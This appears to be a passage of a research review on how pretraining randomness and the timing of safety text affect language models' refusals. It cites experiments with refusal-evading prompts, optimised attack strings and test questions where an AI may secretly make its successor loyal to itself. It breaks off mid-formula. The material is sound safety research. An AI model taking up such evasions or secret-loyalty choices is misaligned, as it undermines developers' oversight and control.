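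Chang and colleagues gave all 75 pretrained models the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, and then the same DPO. They did this twice for each model, changing only the order of the post-training examples, which made 150 finished models. Each finished model answered 3,212 prompts 20 times, and every prompt contained a harmful request inside text meant to get round a refusal. An automatic classifier labelled each answer as a refusal or not, so every model had a non-refusal rate for every prompt.

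The researchers then correlated the two models' rates across all the prompts. With only 20 answers, a rate is a rough estimate. If a model's true rate on a prompt is 50%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points. Even two identical models would therefore correlate at less than 1. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues used

corrected correlation = r / √(ρ₁ × ρ₂)

where r is the observed correlation and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two models' reliabilities. A model's reliability is the correlation to expect between its own rates if it answered all the prompts 20 times on two occasions. They estimated it by comparing each model's odd-numbered and even-numbered answers. If both reliabilities are 0.945, an observed correlation of 0.930 becomes 0.984.

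| What the two models share | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes.

A correlation of 0.811 is still high, partly because some prompts are hard for every model to refuse. For 1,212 of the prompts, Chang and colleagues could estimate how much the request and the surrounding text each contributed to this shared difficulty. After they subtracted both effects, the gap between models from the same run and models from different runs grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

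The pattern of refusals was distinctive enough to identify a model's pretraining run. The researchers took a model post-trained in one order and looked for the model with the most similar refusals among 75 post-trained in the other order, one from each run. The closest match came from the same run every time, and 98% of the time when they compared only 50 random prompts. They identified the data recipe of a run they had not used as a reference in only 24 of 50 cases.

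The classifier is a weak point because it labelled 52.8% of answers as non-refusals, while a correction based on human labels puts the figure at 27.8%. Two models from one pretraining run often give nearly identical answers, so the classifier could make the same mistake on both and inflate their correlation. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. Without the correction for noise, the gap in correlation between models from the same run and models from different runs was 0.156 with their labels and 0.203 with the classifier's. The 95% interval for the human figure is 0.036 to 0.294, so the gap is probably real, but its size is less certain than the main results suggest.

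The gap also appeared with a different set of safety examples (0.178, compared with 0.175 for the same models with the original set).

### Which prompts fail and how many

The correlation between two models' failure rates does not depend on the overall level of those rates. If one model fails to refuse three prompts 10%, 20% and 30% of the time and another fails 40%, 50% and 60% of the time, their correlation is 1, although the second model is much less safe. These results therefore do not mean that pretraining data has little effect on safety.

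Chang and colleagues therefore also compared each model's average non-refusal rate. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance between models (95% interval 12% to 70%), the pretraining run for 32% (16% to 59%) and the post-training seed for 19% (11% to 37%). The data recipe had the largest estimated effect on how often a model failed to refuse, even though it had little effect on which prompts the model failed on. The intervals are wide, however, and the recipes were general-purpose, built from five source datasets. Changing the amount of safety text, or when a model sees it, could have a larger effect.

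Random differences between runs make it risky to judge a recipe by a single model. Chang and colleagues compared every pair of recipes using one model from each. In 23.4% of these comparisons, the recipe that looked safer had the higher average non-refusal rate across all six of its models. A single model's rate typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.44 points, about the same as the standard deviation of the recipes' averages (3.5 points). With three pretraining runs per recipe, the typical difference fell to 1.99 points.

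A developer who releases one model can still learn a lot from testing it, because users will get the weights that were tested. The results are much weaker evidence about the next model trained on the same recipe.

### The same seed does not give the same model

Chang and colleagues tested whether keeping a model's seed reproduces its refusals. They pretrained one of the DataDecide models twice more from its original seed. The reruns had exactly the same initial weights and data order as the original, but used different GPUs and slightly different software. The researchers also trained two models, each with the initial weights of one DataDecide run and the data order of another. All of these models then went through the usual post-training.

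The last column of the table gives the correlation between runs that used the same data but different initial weights and data orders. It differs slightly between rows because the comparisons used different sets of models.

| What the two pretraining runs share | Correlation | Runs sharing neither |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | 0.844 | 0.814 |
| Initial weights only | 0.822 | 0.823 |
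| Data order only | 0.822 | 0.823 |

For this recipe, models from one pretraining run correlated at 0.985. Fixing the seed therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap between a new run and the original. The two reruns used the same processors and software and still correlated at only 0.851, so the change of hardware does not explain this.

Even the small advantage of sharing a seed is doubtful. The first rerun correlated at 0.839 with the original and at an average of 0.828 with the runs from the other two seeds. On harmless prompts, which models sometimes refuse by mistake, runs from the same seed agreed less than runs from different seeds (0.819 versus 0.851). All the reruns repeat a single seed, so repeating another seed might give a somewhat different result.

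Sharing only the initial weights or only the data order had no detectable effect. Similarly, in Yang and Park's small transformers, neither one alone predicted how well a model would generalise. But Chang and colleagues had only four pretrained models for this test, and the standard errors were 0.04 to 0.05 when they allowed for the choice of models. Sharing just the initial weights or just the data order could therefore still have a small effect.

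The reruns differed because of rounding noise in the graphics processors. To see how quickly such runs diverge, Chang and colleagues trained three more copies from the same seed for 100 steps. After one step, nearly every table of weights differed between copies, by about 2.5 parts per million overall. After 100 steps, the difference was about 2%. By step 2,500, less than 4% of the way through training, the first full rerun was 86% as far from the original as runs with different seeds were from each other. By the end of training, it was 94% as far. This fits the finding that disturbing a single weight early in training can change where a run ends up.

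The change was not visible in the loss on text held out from training. The two reruns reached 2.649 and 2.652, while the three DataDecide runs on this recipe averaged 2.655.

Post-training was much easier to reproduce. When Chang and colleagues repeated only the post-training of OLMo 2 1B with the same seed, the two finished models correlated at 0.997. They also repeated the post-training of 12 models while changing how the program divided the work among processors. The average correlation was 0.9999, and no refusal rate on any of the seven prompt sources changed by more than 2.3 points.

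Hardware noise affected these runs too, so its effect seems to depend on the stage of training. Post-training starts from pretrained weights, and here it used low learning rates for about 16,000 steps. Similarly, copies of the forked image classifiers stayed closer together when they separated later.

A developer who wants to reproduce a model's refusals should therefore keep the pretrained weights, because the data, code and seed are not enough. Deterministic training of the kind DeepSeek describes would allow an exact repeat, but would not help predict the effect of changing the recipe.

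### How repeated runs drift apart and come back together

Models can reach nearly the same accuracy and still disagree on many questions. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) includes ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run used about 300 billion tokens and had its own initial weights and data order. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was consistent across runs of the same size, except for two of the ten 410-million-weight models, whose loss had spiked during training.

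To measure agreement on individual answers, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement between seeds, measured by kappa, peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, when the models had just begun to do better than guessing. It fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. If models choose each of four options equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means that two of them give the same answer 62.5% of the time.

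Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten runs at each size to follow this process more closely. They compared the probabilities that two models, p and q, give to every possible next token s:

KL(p, q) = sum over s of p(s) × log[p(s) / q(s)]

This divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If one model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.37 nats. Fehlauer and colleagues found four phases.

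| Training steps | What the models learn | Difference between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost nothing, so every token is about equally likely | Hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | How common each token is | Falls sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | How to use the preceding text | Rises sharply |
| 2,000 onwards | Better predictions from context | Slowly falls in larger models |

The loss fell throughout, so the models were improving in the third phase even as they became less alike. In the fourth phase, larger models became similar again faster. The smallest models ended about as different from one another as they had started.

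The predictions of larger models converged late in training, but agreement on multiple-choice answers stayed flat. Two models' probabilities can move closer without changing which option each ranks highest. Predictions agreed well on common tokens and on grammatical words such as "the", but on rare tokens they ended further apart than before training. Prompts written to bypass refusals are unusual text, so convergence on ordinary text may not carry over to them.

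Chang and colleagues' results do not settle whether scale narrows the gap between models from the same pretraining run and models from different runs. On one data recipe, the gap was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. The fall at the largest size is modest, and each size had only three pretraining runs.

### Internal components that vary between runs

Differences between runs also matter to researchers who study or monitor a model's internal parts. An attention head is a component that determines which earlier tokens the model draws information from. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared heads across repeated runs of transformers with up to 124 million weights. They trained each of the smaller designs 50 times. For each head in one model, they searched the same layer of every other run for the head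 with the most similar attention pattern on 100 prompts, then averaged the similarity of these best matches.

In an eight-layer model, the heads' average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers were generally the least stable, and the dip was larger in deeper models. Each score is the best of several candidates, so even 0.70 may overstate the similarity. The residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, was much more stable than individual heads. Weight decay also made the heads considerably more stable.

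Induction heads form in every run, but these results suggest that other heads may not. After retraining a model, researchers might have to rebuild a safety monitor that relies on a particular middle-layer head, while one that reads the residual stream is more likely to still work. Bali and colleagues did not test heads involved in refusal.

### Average scores and biases in larger models

*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) has the largest models with repeated pretraining runs among these studies. The team trained ten models with 7 billion weights on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the initial weights. Average scores were very similar. On HellaSwag, a test of about 10,000 everyday situations to complete, the mean score was 70.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.12 points across the ten models. The spread was larger on small tests, at 2.04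 points on one with 100 questions. None of the 13 tests measured refusals.

Smaller models may vary more from run to run. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, warns that when a model with 1.3 billion weights is trained on 100 billion tokens, changing the initial weights or data order can shift accuracy by 2% to 4%. A two-point improvement in a single run could therefore be chance.

A deliberate change early in training can still have a consistent average effect. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained models for 500 steps on artificial sequences of matching brackets before ordinary pretraining. In models with 3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, this raised the average score on ten tests by 1.2 points with one data mixture and 1.6 with another. At 7 billion weights,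 the gain was 1.0 point after 75.5 billion tokens. In shorter runs, 500 extra steps on ordinary text had almost no effect, so the gain probably did not come from extra training alone.

Yamaguchi and colleagues used three seeds for only one comparison, at 3 billion weights. All the others had one run per condition, so the evidence for a real effect is largely that gains were similar across model sizes and mixtures. A single pair of runs can be very misleading. On one mixture, the model that started with brackets scored 3.0 points higher on grammar after 21 billion tokens but 15.5 points lower after 100 billion.

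Social and cognitive biases also seem to depend strongly on the pretrained model. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), which presents the repeated BERT runs that Kwok and colleagues later fine-tuned, reports a measure of gender bias in how models interpret pronouns. The researchers fine-tuned each pretrained model five times and averaged the results. The averages had a standard deviation of 0.11 across pretraining seeds, compared with an expected 0.05 if the pretraining seed made no difference.

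Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, reached a similar conclusion with OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They fine-tuned each model on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three seeds each, and measured 32 biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. But OLMo and T5 differ in design and pretraining data as well as in chance events, so this experiment cannot show how much would change if someone pretrained OLMo again.

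### Safety scores after fine-tuning

The fine-tuning seed affects how often a model refuses more than which prompts it refuses. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-weight Llama model and a 7-billion-weight Mistral model on two sets of ordinary instructions that contained no safety questions. They used five seeds for each combination of model and instruction set, and measured the share of 440 harmful requests that each fine-tuned model fulfilled.

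Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but by varying amounts. The score varied most for a Llama model after four passes through the data, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. Some noise in the score comes from the models choosing their words partly at random. With 440 requests, that noise has a standard error of at most 2 points, so it would typically spread five equally harmful models over less than 5 points. The seed therefore probably contributed to the 9-point range, although this range will exaggerate the seed's usual effect because it is the widest of many.

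Chang and colleagues saw similar shifts when they ran the DPO stage for OLMo 2 1B with three different data orders. Refusal rates differed by 2.8 to 7.6 points, depending on the source of the prompts, but the correlation across prompts was 0.981 to 0.989. A new post-training seed can therefore change how often a model refuses overall while barely changing which prompts it is relatively weak on.

Error bars on test scores often leave out variation between training runs because they cover only sampling variation, the uncertainty from using a limited number of questions or answers. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning study, reports that variation between runs was about twice as large as sampling variation. For the 7-billion-weight models that Madaan and colleagues pretrained, variation between seeds was generally smaller than the uncertainty from the limited number of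 questions. A developer therefore cannot use an error bar from one kind of training for another, and measuring the right one takes several runs.

### Refusals in models above 7 billion weights

None of these studies repeats a pretraining run for a model with more than 7 billion weights, and Chang and colleagues compare refusals only in models with up to 1 billion. It remains unknown how similar the refusals would be after two pretraining runs of a much larger model.

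Agreement between runs might be higher for larger models, because their predictions reconverged faster in Fehlauer and colleagues' experiments and more extensive safety training might override differences left by pretraining. It might also be lower, because predictions converged least on rare text, and Kwok and colleagues found that longer pretraining sometimes made language models more sensitive to small disturbances during fine-tuning. If a large model refuses nearly everything, two runs could also have almost the same refusal rate but fail on different prompts.

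Computing time is the main obstacle to finding out. One of Chang and colleagues' pretraining reruns took about 745 hours of processor time, roughly 25 times as much as post-training one model. They cite about 15,000 hours, on an older type of processor, for each of Madaan and colleagues' ten 7-billion-weight runs. Giving those ten models identical safety training would extend the refusal comparison to seven times its present size without any new pretraining, but van der Wal and colleagues noted in 2025 that the models' weights were not public.

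## When safety text appears during pretraining

Refusals vary between pretraining runs partly by chance, but developers can also choose when to train a model on text about safety. They can spread this text throughout pretraining or save it for the end, just before post-training. If timing matters, two models trained on the same documents and given the same post-training could still differ in how robust their refusals are.

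### Feedback throughout or only at the end

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports an early comparison, using models with 124 million weights trained on 3.32 billion tokens. An automatic scorer rated each sentence for a fault such as toxicity or personal data, and the researchers put a marker before the sentence to label it acceptable or unacceptable. The model still learned from the bad sentences but came to associate them with the "unacceptable" marker. At test time, the researchers started each text with the "acceptable" marker. The average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining.

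Korbak and colleagues then tried using the markers for only part of the run. The model produced about 1.3 items of personal data per 1,000 characters with markers throughout, 1.8 with markers in only the last half, and 2.3 with markers in only the last tenth. Early markers also made the model harder to attack. After ten rounds of searching for better prompts, it leaked as much personal data as a model trained with late markers did after one round.

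All these runs ended with the same training method and went through the data in the same order, so the differences in their results came from their training histories. But the model with markers throughout also saw ten times as much marked text as the one with markers in the last tenth. Korbak and colleagues link the benefit to the quantity of feedback. Their experiment can't show whether early feedback helps more than the same amount of late feedback.

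### Equal refusal rates that later diverge

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of an OLMo 2 1B checkpoint taken after 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens, using a different kind of text for each: general web pages, web pages chosen with a different filter, discussion of norms and AI behaviour, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic educational material. The safety text described harmful requests, gave unsafe draft answers and then criticised or revised those answers.

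Every branch then went through the same post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used 100,000 examples, some of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. DPO used 60,000 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI system rates answers. These ratings favour helpfulness, so any loss of refusal is a side effect of training for helpfulness.

After SFT, the web-text and safety-text branches were within about a point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. No other branch differed significantly from the safety branch in refusal either. Lu and colleagues then measured how much refusal each branch lost during DPO, which they call refusal erosion:

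refusal erosion = refusal rate after SFT − refusal rate after DPO

The table gives the erosion in percentage points on three sets of harmful requests, averaged over three seeds. The first column is for a model that went straight from the 49-billion-token checkpoint to SFT.

| Test | No extra text | Web text | Safety text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 |
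| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

DPO lowered the web branch's refusal rate from 89.5% to 57.3%, a drop of 32.2 points, and the safety branch's from 88.2% to 64.2%, a drop of 24.0 points. The safety branch therefore finished 6.9 points higher. This gap is smaller than the 8.2-point difference between the drops because the safety branch started 1.3 points lower.

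A developer who compared these two models after SFT would have judged them equally safe, but the models then reacted differently to the same further training. Safety checks made partway through training may therefore not remain valid. Lu and colleagues recommend that developers report what a model trained on last along with its test scores.

The three seeds cover SFT, DPO and testing, but not the 500 million tokens before them. Each branch was trained on those tokens only once, so the reported spread leaves out any chance variation from the stage being studied. An 8.2-point difference is more than twice the typical gap between a single model and its recipe's average in Chang and colleagues' repeated pretraining runs. The branches also shared their first 49 billion tokens, so they should differ less by chance than independent runs do.

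### What the safety text changed

In a check with one seed, DPO moved the weights of both branches by almost exactly the same relative amount. This counts against the simplest explanation, that DPO hardly changed the safety branch. The safety branch also did not simply copy refusal phrases from its extra text, since the text about norms and AI behaviour contained more explicit refusals but gave no consistent protection.

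Lu and colleagues suggest that refusal may last longer when a model has learned it together with reasons and criticism, though they did not find a mechanism. But synthetic educational text also preserved refusal on two of the three tests, and after DPO the educational branch's average refusal rate did not differ significantly from the safety branch's (p = 0.59). With three seeds, this doesn't establish that the two rates are equal, but it weakens the claim that the protection comes from safety content in particular.

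The refusals that survived DPO were also indiscriminate, which makes them less useful than an ability to recognise harm. The safety branch again kept more of its refusals than the web branch, by 13.5 points on a set of mostly harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and by 13.2 points on XSTest's unsafe prompts in the same check. A separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' answers were. The safety branch also scored 0.9 points lower on general ability.

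The refusal scores look reliable. Lu and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if one of ten phrases, such as "I cannot", appeared in its first 300 characters. When they rescored answers by meaning, using a classifier, the two methods agreed on 97% to 99% of them. Before calculating the erosion in the table, they also removed the 196 of 1,000 BeaverTails prompts that overlapped with the safety text.

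### The same text in opposite orders

To test timing directly, Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on the same 500 million tokens of safety text and 500 million tokens of filtered web text, but in opposite orders. Both branches again received identical SFT and DPO. The last column is the average of the other three.

| Order | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest, unsafe prompts | Average erosion |
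|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, then safety text | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 | 20.9 |
| Safety text, then web text | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 | 35.9 |

Refusal eroded by 15 points more when the safety text came first. That branch lost about as much refusal as branches that had seen no safety text, so 500 million tokens of web text were enough to undo the protection.

This is a stronger test than the comparison between kinds of text, because both branches were trained on the same documents and had the same final settings. The result is a clear case of path dependence in a behaviour that matters for safety. It also counts against the suggestion, from work on critical learning periods, that early safety text might keep its influence on behaviour that later text doesn't address. Ordinary web pages presumably contain little about how an assistant should treat harmful requests, yet the influence disappeared.

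However, "early" here means only 500 million tokens earlier, in a model already trained on 49 billion. The experiment doesn't test safety text at the start of pretraining, when a network's representations are still forming.

### Other training methods and smaller doses

The difference between web and safety text also appeared under reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues trained both branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, with a reward for correct answers. Both reached about 59% accuracy, so they had learned the task about equally well. Refusals unrelated to arithmetic fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch. After training on a second arithmetic task, they fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points, respectively.

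When human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models, replaced the AI ratings, DPO reduced refusal less (by 9.1 and 6.8 points), but the order was the same. Pythia-1B, a model from another family, showed a larger difference. After about 50 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining and another 500 million of web or safety text, DPO removed 25.3 points from the web branch and 10.5 from the safety branch. This comparison is less clean because the Pythia branches were less evenly matched after SFT, with refusal at 84.3% for web and 79.6% for safety. But the safety branch still ended with more refusal, 69.1% against 59.0%, despite starting further behind.

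The protection shrank when the extra text made up a smaller share of training. In the table, the extra text is always 500 million tokens. The table's first figure is slightly higher than the earlier 8.2 points because the table's averages include the overlapping prompts.

| Tokens before the extra text | Extra text as a share of them | Protection from safety text (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 |
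| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | 0.5 |

The middle figure varied so much between seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, that the true value may be zero. Shortening the extra stage at the 49-billion-token checkpoint had a similar effect. The branches still differed clearly with 50 million tokens, but hardly at all with 5 million. The length of the extra stage therefore matters even when the starting checkpoint is the same.

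If the effect depends on safety text's share of the training data, matching the original share in a model trained on 4 trillion tokens would take about 40 billion tokens of safety text. The collection that Lu and colleagues used has 219 million unique tokens, so a developer would have to repeat it more than 180 times or write far more. Such a model may also need safety text less. At 4 trillion tokens, even the web branch still refused about 85% of harmful requests after DPO, compared with 57% for its counterpart at 49 billion.

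### Starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of training

Other researchers have varied when safety text is introduced over a whole pretraining run. They built on *Safety Pretraining* (2025), which presents a method for turning unsafe web pages into safer training text. The method includes rewriting harmful passages to explain the danger, creating conversations in which an assistant refuses and gives moral reasons, and marking unsafe text with a special tag. Using these measures from the start of pretraining reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 38.8% to 8.4% on standard tests.

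Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, applied the same measures at different times. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. Each model began on text automatically rated as safe, and they added the modified unsafe text after 0%, 20% or 60% of training. A fourth model, which they label 100%, trained on safe text throughout.

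The researchers tested each model after pretraining, after instruction tuning, and after one further pass of fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. They generated answers in two ways. Ordinary sampling picks each token at random from the ten most likely ones. SafeBeam, a search procedure, develops ten possible answers at once and repeatedly drops the half most likely, according to the model's predictions, to lead to the unsafe-text tag.

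| Test | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | 20% | 0% |
| Against optimised attack strings | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Sam and colleagues plot the success rates of harmful requests without listing the values, but the plots' axes give a rough idea of their size, extending to 35% after pretraining, 6% after instruction tuning and 60% after the mathematics fine-tuning. Instruction tuning, which included refusal examples, left success rates so low that the timing of safety text could make little difference. The clearest differences appeared only after the harmless mathematics fine-tuning had weakened the refusals again, much as the branches in the OLMo experiment separated only during DPO.

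Introducing safety text early in pretraining did not make the models noticeably less helpful. Under ordinary sampling, these models complied slightly more often with harmless requests. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more harmless requests, but the answers they did give were more helpful.

### Why the best start depends on how answers are generated

SafeBeam relies on the model's ability to predict the tag. During pretraining, the tag appeared at each position in an unsafe passage with a probability of 5%. A model that has learned this well should therefore predict

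probability of the tag ≈ 0.05 × probability that the passage is unsafe

If one answer is 90% likely to be unsafe and another is 10% likely, their tag probabilities are 4.5% and 0.5%, a gap large enough for SafeBeam to drop the right one easily. A model with less practice might assign 2.6% and 2.4%, which are so close that a small error could reverse the choice. Starting at 0% of pretraining gives the model the most practice with the tag.

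Ordinary sampling doesn't use the tag this way, so predicting it better doesn't directly make the answers safer. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit more here from first learning general knowledge from safe text. Measurements inside the models support the explanation for SafeBeam. Sam and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each model's internal activity to separate safe from unsafe passages. It worked best when the safety measures began early, and the advantage of starting early was larger with tags.

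The explanation doesn't account for the last row of the table. For that test, an algorithm searched for a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, would make the model begin its answer with "Sure". SafeBeam worked better in the models that started at 20% or 60% than in the one that started at 0%. If practice with the tag were all that mattered, it should have worked best in the model that started at 0%.

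### Timing, amount and the number of runs

Sam and colleagues acknowledge that the starting time also determined how much safety data each model received. The first model trained on the modified mixture for 600 billion tokens, the second for 480 billion and the third for 240 billion. To match the first model's total, the model that started at 60% would need a mixture 2.5 times as rich in safety data.

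Starting earlier also means training on more safety data, which could explain some of the results. SafeBeam worked best with the earliest start, but that could be entirely due to the larger amount of tagged text. The 20% start's advantage over the 60% start after fine-tuning could also come entirely from having twice as much safety data. But under ordinary sampling, the 20% start did better than the 0% start with a fifth less safety data. More data cannot explain that result, so if it is real, timing probably matters.

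It is uncertain whether the effect is real, because each condition appears to have had only one pretraining run. The five seeds behind the error bands are repeated samples of answers from the same model or repeated fits of the linear classifier, so the bands don't measure how much the results would change with another pretraining run. One run took 32 processors six to seven days, or about 5,000 processor-hours. Two more runs of each of the four conditions would take about 40,000 processor-hours.

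### Text about how AI systems behave

Safety text can include descriptions of AI systems as well as text about refusing requests. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied such descriptions in *Alignment Pretraining*. A model that has read many stories about treacherous AI might behave treacherously when told that it is an AI. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a stage with longer and higher-quality documents.

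Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 questions, with the help of another language model, to measure behaviour. Each question describes a situation and offers one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The researchers then generated millions of documents, such as news articles and research papers, in which an AI faces a similar situation and acts well. They also generated a second set in which AI systems act badly. Each set made up about 1% of a different model's training text.

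The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Text about badly behaved AI raised this to 51%, and text about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. Removing most discussion of AI from the ordinary data lowered it only to 31%, so good examples helped more than removing bad ones did.

The generated documents covered the same situations as these questions, with about 2,800 documents per question, so the models may partly have learned the answers. On 1,503 other questions with no matching documents, the share of misaligned choices still fell from 40% to 6%. That rules out simple memorisation, but these questions were of the same kind as the first set. Fictional stories about good AI companions, which resembled the questions less, had much less effect.

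All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO. When the prompt didn't describe the assistant, the ordinary model chose misaligned actions 35% of the time and the model trained on good examples 13%, so the gap between them had shrunk from 36 to 22 points. When the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the rates were 34% and 9%.

Post-training therefore reduced the effect without removing it, but stronger ordinary training might achieve as much as the added text. OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B, which were not trained on the generated documents, scored 17% and 15% on the same questions without a description, and 8% and 13% with one. The comparison is loose because these models differ from the experimental models in many ways, but the added text may help less in models with more thorough training.

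### Early and late examples of AI behaviour

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents only during midtraining, or only in an extra stage of 1 billion tokens at the end. Both late versions used about 500 million tokens of generated text, compared with 5.5 billion for the models trained on it throughout. The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices on the questions with matching documents.

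| Added text | When | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7 | 34.9 |
| Well-behaved AI | Throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| Well-behaved AI | Midtraining only | 6.0 | 24.2 |
| Well-behaved AI | Extra stage at the end | 0.9 | 15.2 |
| Badly behaved AI | Throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| Badly behaved AI | Midtraining only | 67.2 | 44.6 |
| Badly behaved AI | Extra stage at the end | 73.5 | 45.7 |

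Before post-training, later text had the stronger effect in both raising and lowering the rate of misaligned choices, even with a tenth as many documents. Good examples in the last stage almost eliminated such choices. But much of that advantage disappeared during post-training, which raised the rate by 14 points in the model that saw good examples in the last stage and by only 4 in the one that saw them throughout. The two models finished within 2 points of each other.

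The models that saw the safety text throughout and those that saw it only in midtraining had the same midtraining mixture and post-training. With good examples, they still finished 11 points apart, at 13.2% and 24.2%. This is path dependence, but the extra 5 billion tokens of good examples could explain the gap even if early training has no special role.

The midtraining and final-stage models are the best matched pair because they had equal amounts of generated text. The final-stage model did 9 points better after post-training. However, the generated text made up half of the final stage and only about 1% of midtraining, so its position in training and its concentration changed together.

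Text about badly behaved AI made the finished model worse than the ordinary one when it was added late in training, but better when it was included throughout, at 27% against 35%. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that clearly learns early what bad behaviour looks like may be easier to train away from it. But the same model also became less misaligned at the start of midtraining, while it was still being trained on such documents, and they have no clear explanation for this.

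The results could be due to chance, because Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat any pretraining run. A full run takes about 20,000 processor-hours, or $35,000 by their estimate. Their error bars cover only the variation across eight ways of wording and ordering each question. Differences of 2 points between finished models should therefore not count as evidence, but the gap between 35% and 13% is harder to attribute to chance.

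### Whether early or late placement is better

"Early" means different things in these experiments, which may be why their results seem to disagree. Safety text had to come last in the OLMo experiment, an early start often did best in the 1.7-billion-weight models, and both early and late text worked in the 6.9-billion-weight models.

| Comparison | Safety text at the end of every run? | Equal amounts? | Better placement |
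|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, opposite orders | No | Yes | Late |
| Sam and colleagues, start at 0%, 20% or 60% | Yes | No | Early after fine-tuning, otherwise mixed |
| Tice and colleagues, throughout or in a final stage | Yes | No | Late before post-training, about equal after |
| Korbak and colleagues, throughout or last part | Yes | No | Throughout |

Only Lu and colleagues stopped giving a model safety text before pretraining ended, and the protection then disappeared. In the other experiments, models that received safety text early kept receiving it until the end. Those experiments support long exposure over short exposure, but they give no reason to move safety text from the end of pretraining to the beginning.

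The outcomes also differ, since refusing a harmful request, choosing the better of two described actions and avoiding toxic language are separate behaviours that timing may affect differently. Early examples can have a lasting advantage in some settings, as they did in the synthetic language of Bruijns and colleagues.

For now, developers have the strongest reason to include more than a minimal amount of safety text in the last part of pretraining and to retest refusals after every later stage. It is still unclear whether including safety text earlier adds anything. An experiment could settle this by giving four groups of models the same safety documents either all early, all late, spread evenly, or half at each end of pretraining. Each group would need several pretraining runs, followed by identical post-training and a round of harmless fine-tuning. If the early group lost its refusals and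 the evenly spread group did no better than the late one, the advantage of starting early would be explained by the amount of safety text.

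## The order and strength of post-training stages

Lu and colleagues found that when models refuse equally often, the next stage of post-training can reduce refusals much more in some than in others. Their models differed in how pretraining ended, but earlier post-training stages can also change how a model responds to later ones, so the order of these stages is part of the training history too.

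### A model's own answers become its training data

In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers usually choose the text in advance, so a model that has picked up a bad habit gets the same next example as one that hasn't. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes answers and a grader scores them. The model can learn only from answers it writes, so an early habit affects which answers can be rewarded later.

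Suppose a model has three ways of handling a problem. It uses method A 1% of the time, method B 20% of the time, and something else the other 79%. A and B always earn a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. In a simple form of RL, each method has a score that sets how often the model uses it. A small training step changes that score, on average, by

learning rate × probability of the method × (its reward − average reward)

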